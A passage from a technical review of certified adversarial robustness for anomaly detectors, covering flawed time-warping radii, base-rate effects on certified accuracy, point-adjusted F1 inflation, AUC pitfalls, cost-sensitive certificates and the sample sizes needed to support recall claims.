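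The paper's formula gives a larger radius, $\sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M$, where $M$ is the largest $\Delta_i$. Its proof assumes that the attacker leaves the allowed range at only one time step, but an attacker who spreads the change over many steps can exceed the $\ell_2$ limit $r$ at a smaller Keogh distance. For 50 readings with $\Delta_i=0.1$ each, so that $R=0.707$, and with $r=0.8$, the derivation above certifies a radius of 0.093, while the paper's formula gives 0.287. An attacker who moves every reading 0.014 beyond its range has a Keogh distance of only 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.807, which exceeds $r$ and is therefore outside the certificate. The true time-warping distance allows the same kind of attack, for example with a steadily rising signal that arrives four steps early with its values slightly increased.

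The reported radii are therefore too large if the researchers computed them with the published formula. Across 24 combinations of detector and dataset, the mean radius ranges from 0.011 to 0.351. The table also lists maximum radii of 2.24, 2.32 and 2.35, although no radius can exceed 1.23 with the stated 1,000 noisy copies, $\sigma=0.5$ and an error level of 0.001.

A wider matching window makes the certificates smaller, because readings can move further without penalty. For the detector COUTA on computer server data (SMD), widening the window from two steps to ten reduces the mean radius from 0.090 to 0.074 and the certified proportion from 83% to 71%. Data with many sensors also tend to give smaller radii, since $R$ adds up the unpenalized movement across all sensors.

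### Attacks far beyond the certified radius

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a time-warping budget of 1.0. They describe this as more than the average certified radius of 0.5, but the mean radii in their own results are much smaller. The last three columns give F1 scores under attack:

| Dataset | Mean certified radius | Largest certified radius | Unprotected | $\ell_2$-certified defence | Time-warping defence |
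|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.057 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers (SMD) | 0.083 | 0.386 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water (NIPS-TS-WATER) | 0.070 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.177 | 0.413 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The attack budget is about 6 to 18 times the mean certified radius and exceeds every certified radius in the table. The certificates therefore do not guarantee any of these F1 scores, which measure resistance to one particular attack.

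The time-warping defence does best on all four datasets. Its advantage must come from differences in how the two defences smooth the detector, such as the use of the median or the removal of noise, because computing a certified radius doesn't change any decision. On the Mars rover data, the smoothed detector scores higher under attack (0.784) than it does without an attack in the paper's main results (0.706). The unprotected detector's clean scores also differ between the two experiments, so variation between training runs may explain some of the differences.

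### Does certification make a detector secure?

*Position* argues that certificates do not yet imply security, mainly because an attacked input can also have a certificate. If an adversary moves an anomaly far enough into the region that the detector classifies as normal, the detector may certify the wrong decision with a large radius. The radius then indicates how far the input is from being classified correctly.

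A certificate still rules out any attack smaller than its radius as the cause of the detector's decision. *Position* accepts this for attackers whose limits are known, so the disagreement is about whether operators can know those limits. Physical constraints may set them for some sensors, but a small numerical limit is hard to justify for TCP flags and bytes appended to a file.

Another objection is that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows them where not to search. This matters most if the operator publishes the radii but keeps the detector secret, since an attacker who has the detector can compute the radii anyway. *Position* recommends showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

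The paper also points out that a radius means little without knowledge of the data, because a radius of 2 might contain all the other inputs in one dataset and none in another. Buyers lack fair comparisons of cost. The yearly verification competition covers methods that bound a network's output but leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

*Position* considers two objections to its argument. The first is that even a limited guarantee improves security. The paper agrees, but warns of "security theater" if the word "guarantee" leads operators to neglect other protection. The second is that researchers write for technical readers and can wait until the methods mature to communicate clearly. The paper responds that technical readers also need to know the limits, and that other people in a company may rely on a certificate without understanding those limits.

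The mistakes in the radii for malware and sensor data lend this warning some support. They don't undermine certification itself, because the time-warping formula can be corrected and sound methods can certify malware detectors. They also support the call in *Position* for shared, open code that others can check, similar to OpenDP, a software project for privacy guarantees.

All of these studies use datasets collected in advance, so none provides evidence from detectors in operation. In 2025, *Position* described research projects on certification as still at a low level of technology readiness. Each certificate for the traffic detector requires 200 runs of a language model with 8 billion parameters, which rules out real-time use, according to the paper. Verified rules such as monotonicity avoid this problem because they are proved before the detector goes into service.

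## What one accuracy figure hides when anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector handles 100,000 inputs and 100 of them are anomalies, so the base rate is 0.1%. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is a weighted average of certified recall (CR) and certified specificity (CS), and the base rate $\pi$ sets the weights:

$$\mathrm{CA}(r)=\pi\,\mathrm{CR}(r)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{CS}(r).$$

Certified recall therefore has a weight of only one thousandth.

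| Detector | Certified recall | Certified specificity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0% | 100% | 99.90% |
| Useful detector | 90% | 99% | 98.99% |
| The same detector if every anomaly can evade it | 0% | 99% | 98.90% |

The detector that never raises an alarm has the highest certified accuracy of the three, and its accuracy is the same at every radius. The useful detector is guaranteed to catch 90 anomalies, but it ranks lower because it has no certificate for 999 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Losing all 90 anomalies would lower its certified accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, and no detector can lose more than 0.1 points through evasion at this base rate. An engineer who chose the threshold or noise level by certified accuracy alone would get a detector that hardly ever raises an alarm.

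### Most alarms can be false

The useful detector's guaranteed precision is also low. In the worst case, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8.3% of its alarms are correct.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes the same argument about detectors without an adversary. He starts with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

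He then imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real. Missing some intrusions lowers this share much less. At the 1 in 100,000 rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces it from 66% to 58%.

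Axelsson assumes that a security officer can work with a system in which half the alarms are false, though he considers this generous based on studies of operators in power stations and factories. To guarantee that half its alarms are real, the useful detector would need a certified specificity of 99.91% instead of 99%.

Guaranteed precision depends on the base rate:

$$\text{guaranteed precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{CR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{CR}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{CS})}.$$

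A detector's precision is much higher on a test set with too many anomalies than it will be in use. In the network traffic study, LLaMA3-8B had a certified recall of about 82% and a certified specificity of about 60% on CIC-IDS-2018, where three quarters of the test flows were attacks. At that base rate, its guaranteed precision is 86%. With the same recall and specificity, it would be 0.2% if one flow in 1,000 were an attack.

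Axelsson's calculation assumes that each intrusion affects a single event, which he notes may not be true for anomaly detectors that look for a stolen user identity. An intruder who leaves traces in many events gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm, so a modest recall per event may be enough to catch most intruders.

### The certified confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts anomalies caught and missed, and normal inputs flagged and passed. In a certified confusion matrix, some of these counts are worst-case values. Let $n_1$ be the number of anomalies and $n_0$ the number of normal inputs. Without an attack, the detector catches $TP$ anomalies and raises $FP$ false alarms. Let $TP_r$ be the number of anomalies certified to raise an alarm at radius $r$, and $TN_r$ the number of normal inputs certified to pass at that radius.

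| Attack | Anomalies caught | Anomalies missed | False alarms | Normal inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $TP$ | $n_1-TP$ | $FP$ | $n_0-FP$ |
| Evasion | $TP_r$ | $n_1-TP_r$ | $FP$ | $n_0-FP$ |
| False-alarm | $TP$ | $n_1-TP$ | $n_0-TN_r$ | $TN_r$ |
| Both | $TP_r$ | $n_1-TP_r$ | $n_0-TN_r$ | $TN_r$ |

When the adversary can attack in both directions, the guaranteed measures are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP_r}{n_1},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN_r}{n_0},$$

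$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP_r}{TP_r+n_0-TN_r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP_r}{n_1+TP_r+n_0-TN_r}.$$

Precision and F1 rise as a detector catches more anomalies and fall as it raises more false alarms. Calculating them with the fewest possible detected anomalies and the most possible false alarms therefore gives a valid lower bound for both.

Suppose the useful detector catches 95 anomalies and raises 100 false alarms when nobody attacks:

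| Attack | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 95% | 99.90% | 48.7% | 0.644 |
| Evasion | 99.89% | 90% | 99.90% | 47.4% | 0.621 |
| False-alarm | 99.00% | 95% | 99.00% | 8.7% | 0.159 |
| Both | 98.99% | 90% | 99.00% | 8.3% | 0.151 |

Accuracy changes by less than one point, but the guaranteed F1 falls by more than three quarters. Almost all of the drop in F1 comes from false-alarm attacks, even though only 1% of the normal inputs lack certificates.

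False alarms can also help a later evasion attack. Axelsson repeats old security advice that a burglar should try an alarm system during working hours, because the staff are then used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

The last two rows assume that the adversary can alter every normal input. A thief controls his own payments but usually not those of thousands of other customers. If the adversary can alter at most 100 normal inputs, there can be at most 200 false alarms, and the guaranteed precision under both attacks is 90 out of 290, or 31%. An operator who knows how many normal inputs an adversary can alter can therefore get a much better guarantee from the same certificates.

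Liu and colleagues published the evasion and false-alarm versions of this matrix for their time-series detectors, but not a version for both attacks at once. Their formula for certified accuracy adds the certified anomalies and the certified normal inputs, which is correct only for an attack on both groups. In the example, the formula would give 98.99% for evasion, but the evasion matrix gives 99.89%. Anyone who compares certified accuracies between papers needs to know which sum the researchers used.

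### A fraud detector with certificates for 99.86% of its inputs

Only about 480 of the 284,807 real card transactions that Liu and colleagues used (0.17%) are anomalies. Smoothing provided certificates for the detector COUTA on 99.86% of these transactions but ruined its ranking, and its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003.

A detector that flagged every transaction would have an F1 score of 0.003, with 100% recall and 0.17% precision, but one that caught a single fraud and raised 180 false alarms would get the same score. Liu and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so either description could fit.

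These two detectors both have certificates for 99.86% of inputs, and neither is useful to a bank. But at a radius just above zero, the one that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of at most 0.17%, while the one that flags almost nothing would have more than 99.6%.

The comparison with constant alarms also matters for certified F1 scores, because a detector that flags everything keeps the same F1 score at every radius. On SMAP, a spacecraft dataset in which 13% of the time steps are anomalies, such a detector scores 0.23. Liu and colleagues report a certified F1 score of about 0.5 for COUTA on SMAP under evasion with a time-warping budget of 0.2. This is about 0.27 higher than the score for constant alarms.

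### Point adjustment can make random scores look excellent

Liu and colleagues measure detection with point-adjusted F1 scores, as is common for time series, where anomalies often last many time steps. If the detector flags at least one step of an anomalous segment, point adjustment counts the whole segment as caught. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look at the system.

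Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed how much this can inflate the results. If a detector flags each time step at random with probability $p$, it hits a segment of $L$ steps at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

Suppose a series of 10,000 time steps contains one anomaly lasting 500 steps, and a detector flags 1% of all steps at random. On average, it flags 5 anomalous steps and 95 normal ones, for an F1 score of 0.017. But it has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one step of the anomaly. If it does, point adjustment counts all 500 anomalous steps as detected, while the number of false alarms stays at about 95. Precision rises to 84%, recall to 100% and the F1 score to 0.91.

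The formula printed in the paper divides the probability of missing the segment by the share of anomalies, which can make recall negative. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because Kim and colleagues also tested random scores on real datasets. Adjustment raised the F1 of random scores from between 0.080 and 0.227 to between 0.804 and 0.969. With adjustment, random scores beat all seven published detectors on four of the five datasets.

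Three of these datasets also appear in the study of certified detectors by Liu and colleagues:

| Dataset | Random scores, no adjustment | Random scores, adjusted | Best certified detector, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| MSL | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.910 |
| SMD | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.755 |

None of the certified detectors has a higher F1 score than random anomaly scores do, so their F1 scores provide no evidence that they detect anything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because Kim and colleagues picked the best threshold for the random scores after seeing the results. The certified detectors in the table also have AUCs of 0.96 or more, which random scores would not have.

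The effect is much weaker for short anomalies. If the 500 anomalous steps in the example were split into 50 segments of 10 steps, the same random detector would hit fewer than one segment in ten, and its adjusted F1 score would be about 0.15. Point adjustment cannot lower an F1 score, so it doesn't explain COUTA's score of 0.003 on the card transactions.

Several metrics avoid rewarding random guesses while keeping the idea that one alarm may be enough. Kim and colleagues propose PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. On data from a water treatment plant, they averaged the F1 score over all values of K and got 0.88 for a trained detector and 0.41 for random scores. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends the composite F-score, which counts recall by segments but precision by single time steps. In the example with one long anomaly, the random detector's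 composite F-score is about 0.1.

The composite score also works with certificates. A segment counts as certifiably caught if at least one of its time windows has a certified alarm, because no perturbation within the radius can remove that alarm. This fits how operators respond to alarms. False alarms still count individually.

Kim and colleagues also recommend comparing every detector with an untrained one. They used the size of the sensor readings as the anomaly score. Without point adjustment, this score beat most of the seven published detectors on four of the five datasets. A certificate for a complicated detector is worth less if a simple rule detects anomalies just as well.

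### The same AUC with a recall of 90% or zero

AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But it averages recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and when anomalies are rare, an operator can tolerate only the very lowest of these rates. The part of the curve below a false-alarm rate of 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the AUC.

Suppose we test two detectors, each on 100 anomalies and 99,900 normal inputs, and rank all the inputs by their worst-case scores under attack. With the first detector, 90 anomalies score above every normal input and the other 10 are spread evenly among the normal inputs. With the second, all 100 anomalies score above 95% of the normal inputs but below the remaining 5%.

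| Measure | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Certified AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Certified recall with at most 100 false alarms | 90% | 0% |
| False alarms before it catches half the anomalies | 0 | 4,995 |
| Certified average precision | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Average precision, the last measure in the table, is the average of the precision values at the rank of each anomaly. The first detector would be very useful to a bank, but with the second, staff would have to check almost 5,000 honest payments before they reached the first fraud.

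Real detectors show the same problem. Against pictures of aircraft, the detector ProoD had a certified AUC of 0.674 but a certified recall of zero at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On UCR-2, a series with 0.67% anomalies, the unsmoothed detector DeepSVDDTS in the study by Liu and colleagues had an AUC of 0.900 but a point-adjusted F1 score of only 0.118.

AUC is also easier to inflate than precision-recall measures by trying many settings and reporting the best. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this by giving random detectors several attempts on six time-series benchmarks, including an archive of 250 series. In a single attempt, random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's result on at most 5% of the series for measures based on the ROC curve, and on at most 2% for measures based on precision and recall. With the best of about 10 attempts, the figure for ROC measures rose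 above 25%, while the precision-recall measures generally stayed near the share of anomalies. Researchers who test several noise levels, thresholds and training runs should therefore report all the results, or choose one setup before they see the test data.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, precision and cost

Certified recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the most direct measure for an operator who knows how many alarms the staff can check. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it remains valid when anomalies become rarer, as long as they stay similar. The false-alarm rate can be measured on normal inputs without an attack, as in ProoD's tests, or for the worst case under attack. Only fixing the worst-case rate limits the false alarms an attacker can cause.

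Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) quote Axelsson's advice to judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. Researchers often use a rate of 5%. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalies, that rate produces 4,995 false alarms, so even a detector with perfect recall would have a precision of about 2%.

Precision-recall measures account for the base rate automatically. Certified average precision is a valid lower bound because an attack that moves an anomaly below a normal input in the ranking can only reduce average precision. A random ranking has an average precision close to the base rate, here 0.001, so a value of 0.2 can be a good result. However, these values aren't comparable between datasets with different shares of anomalies, and a value from a balanced test set is weak evidence of performance in use.

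Neither measure takes into account how much a missed anomaly costs compared with a false alarm. If these costs are $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$, the highest total cost under both attacks is

$$c_{\text{miss}}\,(n_1-TP_r)+c_{\text{false}}\,(n_0-TN_r).$$

If a missed fraud costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the useful detector costs at most $10\times100+999=1{,}999$ units, compared with 10,000 for a detector that never raises an alarm. If a missed fraud costs only 10 times as much, the figures are 1,099 and 1,000, so the useful detector is no longer guaranteed to cost less. The two figures are equal when a missed fraud costs 11.1 times as much as a false alarm.

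Expected cost is the best basis for a decision if the operator knows the costs, but they are often uncertain. A bank can estimate its average loss from fraud quite well, but a hospital or power station can hardly put a reliable price on a missed emergency. The cost of an alarm also depends on how the operator responds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when real intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and studies waiting-time policies instead.

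### Certificates that count only costly errors

A certificate can also account for the costs of different errors. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, assign a cost to each kind of misclassification and certify that no attack within a given radius can cause an error with a cost above zero. Errors with zero cost no longer reduce the certified radius.

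This is useful when a detector also names the type of anomaly. Suppose it classifies 50% of an intrusion's noisy copies as a port scan, 35% as password guessing and 15% as normal. Before the allowance for sampling error, the ordinary certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.50)-\Phi^{-1}(0.35)\big)=0.19\sigma,$$

because a small change could turn the port scan into password guessing. The operator would still get an alarm, so this error may cost nothing. If only the verdict "normal" counts as an error, 0.15 replaces 0.35 and the radius grows to $0.52\sigma$. If the operator doesn't need the type at all, it's better to merge the two attack classes before the vote. Then 85% of the copies vote for an alarm, and the radius is $1.04\sigma$.

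For a detector with only two possible decisions, the cost-sensitive radius equals the ordinary one, because each input has only one wrong decision. Error costs can then help only in training and in choosing the threshold. Xin and colleagues change the training to enlarge the certified radius mainly for inputs with high-cost errors.

They tested this on HAM10k, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, with a cost ratio of 10 to 1 for calling a malignant lesion benign versus the opposite. The certificates have an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5:

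| Training method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Certified cost-sensitive robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 40.0% | 0.8% | 0.79% |
| Noisy training images | 82.9% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Noisy training images, reweighted | 80.5% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Margin-CS (the new method) | 83.2% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

The last column never exceeds recall, so it appears to be the certified recall on malignant lesions. SmoothMix and Margin-CS differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy, but one misses almost every malignant lesion and the other detects 41%. Judging by the figures, about 17% of the test images are malignant, so a program that labeled every lesion benign would be about 83% accurate, as high as any in the table.

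Margin-CS is clearly the best of these methods, but it would still be a poor screening tool, since it misses more than half of the malignant lesions even without an attack. Its advantage over simpler methods also varies. On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as costly, giving that class more weight in ordinary noisy training raised the class's certified robustness from 22.3% to 50.6%, while Margin-CS reached 54.8%. Operators can try reweighting first, since it takes little effort and achieved most of the improvement.

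### Smoothing can erase a small class

Randomized smoothing can itself affect accuracy on normal and anomalous inputs unequally. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that smoothing can shrink decision regions, which makes accuracy differ between classes. It also shows that training with noise doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the training objective isn't consistent with the smoothed classifier's decisions.

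A small region surrounded by the other class shows the effect. Suppose each input consists of 100 numbers and the detector assigns inputs inside a ball of radius 2.4 to one class and all others to the other class. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ then has a typical length of 2.5. Even for an input at the centre of the ball, only about 30% of the noisy copies stay inside, so the smoothed detector assigns every input in the ball to the surrounding class.

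If the ball contains the normal inputs, the smoothed detector will flag all of them, accuracy will collapse, and the operator will notice at once. But if the ball contains fraud that closely imitates ordinary payments, the smoothed detector will miss all of it, and at a base rate of 0.1% accuracy will fall by no more than 0.1 percentage points. About 70% of the copies at the centre are classified as normal, which is enough to certify the wrong decision within a radius of 0.13, and the certified proportion includes this as a success.

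Shrinkage may contribute to the low recall on skin lesions, although Xin and colleagues attribute it to the larger number of benign images in the training data. To check this, one can measure recall and specificity on the same inputs before and after smoothing, at the same threshold. If either drops sharply, the noise level is too high for the corresponding class, even if certified accuracy is high.

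### When one figure is enough

Certified accuracy alone is adequate when both groups are about equally common, both kinds of error cost about the same, and these conditions also hold in use. It can also be adequate with rare anomalies if it is high enough. In the worst case, every failure is a missed anomaly, so

$$\mathrm{CR}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\mathrm{CA}}{\pi}.$$

Certified accuracy guarantees some certified recall only if it exceeds the share of normal inputs. When 0.1% of inputs are anomalies, a certified accuracy of 99.99% guarantees a certified recall of at least 90%. A certified accuracy of 99.9% or less guarantees no recall, because a detector that never raises an alarm reaches 99.9%.

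A single certified recall is enough if the adversary can only attempt evasion and the operator has already fixed an acceptable number of false alarms. A single worst-case cost is enough for choosing between detectors if the base rate and both costs are known and stable. In other cases, a reader needs the separate counts for anomalies and normal inputs, from which all the other measures follow. The table below shows a minimal report for the useful detector, to which a real study would add confidence limits:

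| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Certified detector, threshold, and treatment of abstentions | Smoothed detector; threshold set on separate normal data; abstentions raise an alarm |
| Perturbation set and attack direction | $\ell_2$ radius 0.1; evasion and false alarms |
| Test inputs | 100 anomalies, 99,900 normal inputs |
| Base rate expected in use | 0.1% |
| Results without an attack | 95 anomalies caught, 100 false alarms |
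| Certified results | 90 anomalies caught, 98,901 normal inputs passed |
| Certified recall and specificity | 90% and 99% |
| Guaranteed precision at the expected base rate | 8.3% |
| Highest cost, if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 1,999 units, compared with 10,000 without alarms |

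## How many anomalies a test needs, and which kinds

The detector in the last example had certificates for 90 of its 100 test anomalies, but next month's frauds will almost always lie outside the perturbation sets of all 100. The operator could certify each input as it arrives, but *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) notes that this is too slow for most practical systems.

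A claim about future anomalies needs statistics as well as proofs. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) treats certified accuracy on a test set as an estimate of the probability that a random input from the same source gets a correct and certified decision. Certified recall is also an estimate, and the true value for future anomalies may be well below the measured one.

### When every tested anomaly has a certificate

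Let $p$ be the certified recall on future anomalies, and suppose that the $n$ tested anomalies are independent draws from the same source. The chance that all $n$ receive a certificate is $p^n$. If $p$ is so low that this chance is under 5%, a perfect test result would be a rare stroke of luck. The lower limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

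| Anomalies tested, all with certificates | Certified recall on future anomalies is at least |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 50 | 94.2% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, the number of anomalies a test needs is three divided by the acceptable failure rate. A claim of 90% recall needs at least 29 anomalies, so 20 are too few even if the detector catches all of them.

The test needs many more anomalies if a few of them lack certificates. Supporting a certified recall of 99% takes 473 anomalies if one lacks a certificate and 628 if two do. The Clopper-Pearson limit, which randomized smoothing applies to noisy copies of an input, can be applied to anomalies instead and handles any number of failures. If 90 of 100 anomalies have certificates, it gives a certified recall of at least 83.6%.

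The common normal approximation fails here because it estimates the sampling error from the observed failures. With no failures, it gives a lower limit of 100%, even for 20 anomalies. Mu and Lim recommend the exact binomial calculation over the Agresti-Coull approximation, but their example doesn't support the advice. They observe 2 errors in 30 trials and ask whether the true error rate is at most 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that it is. The Agresti-Coull interval starts at 1.5%, which they take as evidence for a rate of at most 1%, although it suggests a higher rate. Neither method therefore supports a rate of at most 1%. The exact calculation is still the safer choice, since it takes a computer no noticeable time.

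### Finding enough anomalies

At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 299,000 inputs to contain 299 anomalies on average. About half of such samples would contain fewer, and a sample needs about 328,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of containing at least 299. Someone also has to identify the anomalies among them.

A test needs far fewer payments if it samples the two groups separately, for example 299 from a file of confirmed frauds and several thousand honest ones. These samples are enough to calculate certified recall and certified specificity, but the operator has to supply the base rate to calculate precision. An error in the base rate matters because using 0.2% instead of 0.1% would raise the example detector's guaranteed precision from 8.3% to 15.3%.

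Sampling error in both recall and specificity also affects precision. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold together with at least 95% confidence. For the example detector, this gives a certified recall of at least 82.4%, a certified specificity of at least 98.94% and a guaranteed precision of 7.2% instead of 8.3%.

Normal inputs are easier to collect, but an operator may need many of them. To support a claim that the false-alarm rate under attack is at most 1 in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 normal inputs, all with certificates.

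A file of confirmed frauds contains only those that somebody discovered. If an earlier version of the detector helped to discover them, the test will be biased towards similar detectors. Related anomalies also reduce the effective sample size. If 299 fraudulent payments came from 12 gangs, and each gang's payments all look alike, the test has effectively sampled 12 cases, and detecting all 12 supports a recall of only 77.9%.

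The limits also assume that the engineer fixed the detector, threshold and noise level before seeing the test anomalies. If the engineer tries ten settings on the same anomalies and keeps the best, dividing the 5% error by ten corrects for this but raises the number of anomalies required for 99% recall from 299 to 528.

### Adding the error level of statistical certificates

The earlier correction for false certificates from randomized smoothing applied to a fixed set of test inputs, but a similar one works for future anomalies. Let $\alpha$ again be the error level for each input. If $p$ is the true share of future anomalies that the smoothed detector catches under every allowed attack, the expected share $Q$ that receives a certificate is at most

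$$Q\le p+(1-p)\,\alpha .$$

Solving for $p$ and replacing $Q$ by its lower binomial limit $Q_{\min}$ gives

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{Q_{\min}-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If all 299 anomalies receive certificates, $Q_{\min}$ is 99.003%, and the corrected limit with $\alpha=0.001$ is 99.002%. The correction never exceeds $\alpha$. The confidence remains 95% because the binomial limit already accounts for both the choice of anomalies and the noise, as long as each anomaly gets fresh noise.

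A cruder method requires all 299 certificates to be true. The chance that at least one is false can be as high as 26%, so confidence would drop from 95% to about 69%. This requirement is unnecessarily strict, because a claim about recall can hold even if a few certificates are false.

### Types and severity

All these limits assume that future anomalies resemble the tested ones and come in the same mix. Suppose 90% of frauds use stolen cards, with a certified recall of 95%, and 10% are account takeovers, with a certified recall of 20%. Overall certified recall is 87.5%. If takeovers grow to half of all frauds, it falls to 57.5%, even though the detector and its recall on each type are unchanged. An adversary who can choose the type of fraud will choose takeovers, so the figure to rely on in that case is 20%.

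GOOD<sub>100</sub>'s certified AUC on handwritten digits was almost perfect against grey photographs but close to zero against letters, so an average of the two would not describe either result.

Each type therefore needs its own count. If a detector catches all 299 anomalies in a test, and 9 of them are takeovers, the result supports 99% recall for the mix of types but only 71.7% for takeovers. To claim 99% recall for each of five types, with 95% confidence that all five claims are true, a bank needs 459 anomalies of each type, or 2,295 in total.

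The severity of the anomalies also matters. Extreme anomalies tend to score far above the threshold and get large certified radii, so a test set full of them makes the detector look better than it is. The test should include the mildest anomalies that still cause harm, since an adversary may settle for these. Good results on mild anomalies can also hide serious failures. If a test contains 99 frauds of $100 each and one of $100,000, and the detector has certificates for only the $100 frauds, its certified recall is 99% by number and 9% by value.

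Testing on known anomalies, however many, cannot bound a detector's error rate on an untested type. Leaving one known type out of training and threshold selection, then testing on it, gives some idea of how the detector handles unfamiliar anomalies, but the result is evidence only about that type.

### Unknown categories in unlabelled data

A bank's recent payments may contain new kinds of fraud that nobody has labelled. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses such data to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of the unknown anomalies. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning it holds with high probability and up to a small error. The method needs a clean set of normal inputs, an unlabelled mixture of normal inputs and anomalies, and an upper limit on the share $\pi$ of anomalies in the mixture.

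Let $F_0(t)$, $F_a(t)$ and $F_m(t)$ be the shares of normal inputs, anomalies and mixed inputs that score at or below $t$. Since $F_m=(1-\pi)F_0+\pi F_a$, the share of anomalies that a threshold of $t$ would miss is

$$F_a(t)=\frac{F_m(t)-(1-\pi)F_0(t)}{\pi}.$$

For example, suppose 10% of the mixture is anomalous, and 99% of the clean inputs and 90% of the mixture score below the threshold. The detector misses $(0.90-0.891)/0.1$, or 9%, of the anomalies. This estimate doesn't require identifying any individual anomaly. The method picks the highest threshold at which the estimate is at most a chosen $q$.

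Dividing by $\pi$ magnifies sampling errors. If $F_m$ is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated miss rate is off by 1 point at $\pi=10\%$ and by 100 points at $\pi=0.1\%$. To guarantee a miss rate of at most $q+\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, each of the two datasets needs more than

$$n=\frac12\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

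inputs. For 90% recall at 95% confidence, with $q=\varepsilon=0.05$, this gives:

| Share of anomalies in the mixture | Inputs needed in each dataset |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

With labels, 29 anomalies can be enough for the same recall. The theorem requires more data than the method usually needs. In a simulation with 1% anomalies and a target recall of 98%, average recall was 93.2% with 10,000 inputs per dataset and 71.0% with 100. To guarantee the recall that the method reliably reached with 10,000 inputs, the theorem would have required 6.4 million.

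The guarantee holds even if the anomaly scores are poor, but the detector then raises more false alarms. On six standard datasets, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. Using a limit that overstated $\pi$ by up to one percentage point raised recall by 1 to 5 points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

This guarantee holds on average over future anomalies, and it assumes they all come from one fixed distribution. It allows the share of anomalies to change later, but not the kinds. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues therefore say such a guarantee doesn't make sense against an adversary.

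A certificate can remove part of that restriction. If the anomaly score is 1-Lipschitz, the operator can lower the chosen threshold by $e$. Every anomaly that would raise an alarm without an attack then still raises one after any change of up to $e$, but false alarms also increase. The combination protects against disguised frauds of the existing kinds, but not against an adversary who switches to a new kind.

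### Accuracy when the whole population shifts

A guarantee can also allow future inputs to differ from the tested ones by a limited amount. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one population into the other. Their model adds Gaussian noise to each input once and decides from that single noisy copy. If the average $\ell_2$ movement is at most $\varepsilon$, accuracy falls by no more than

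$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

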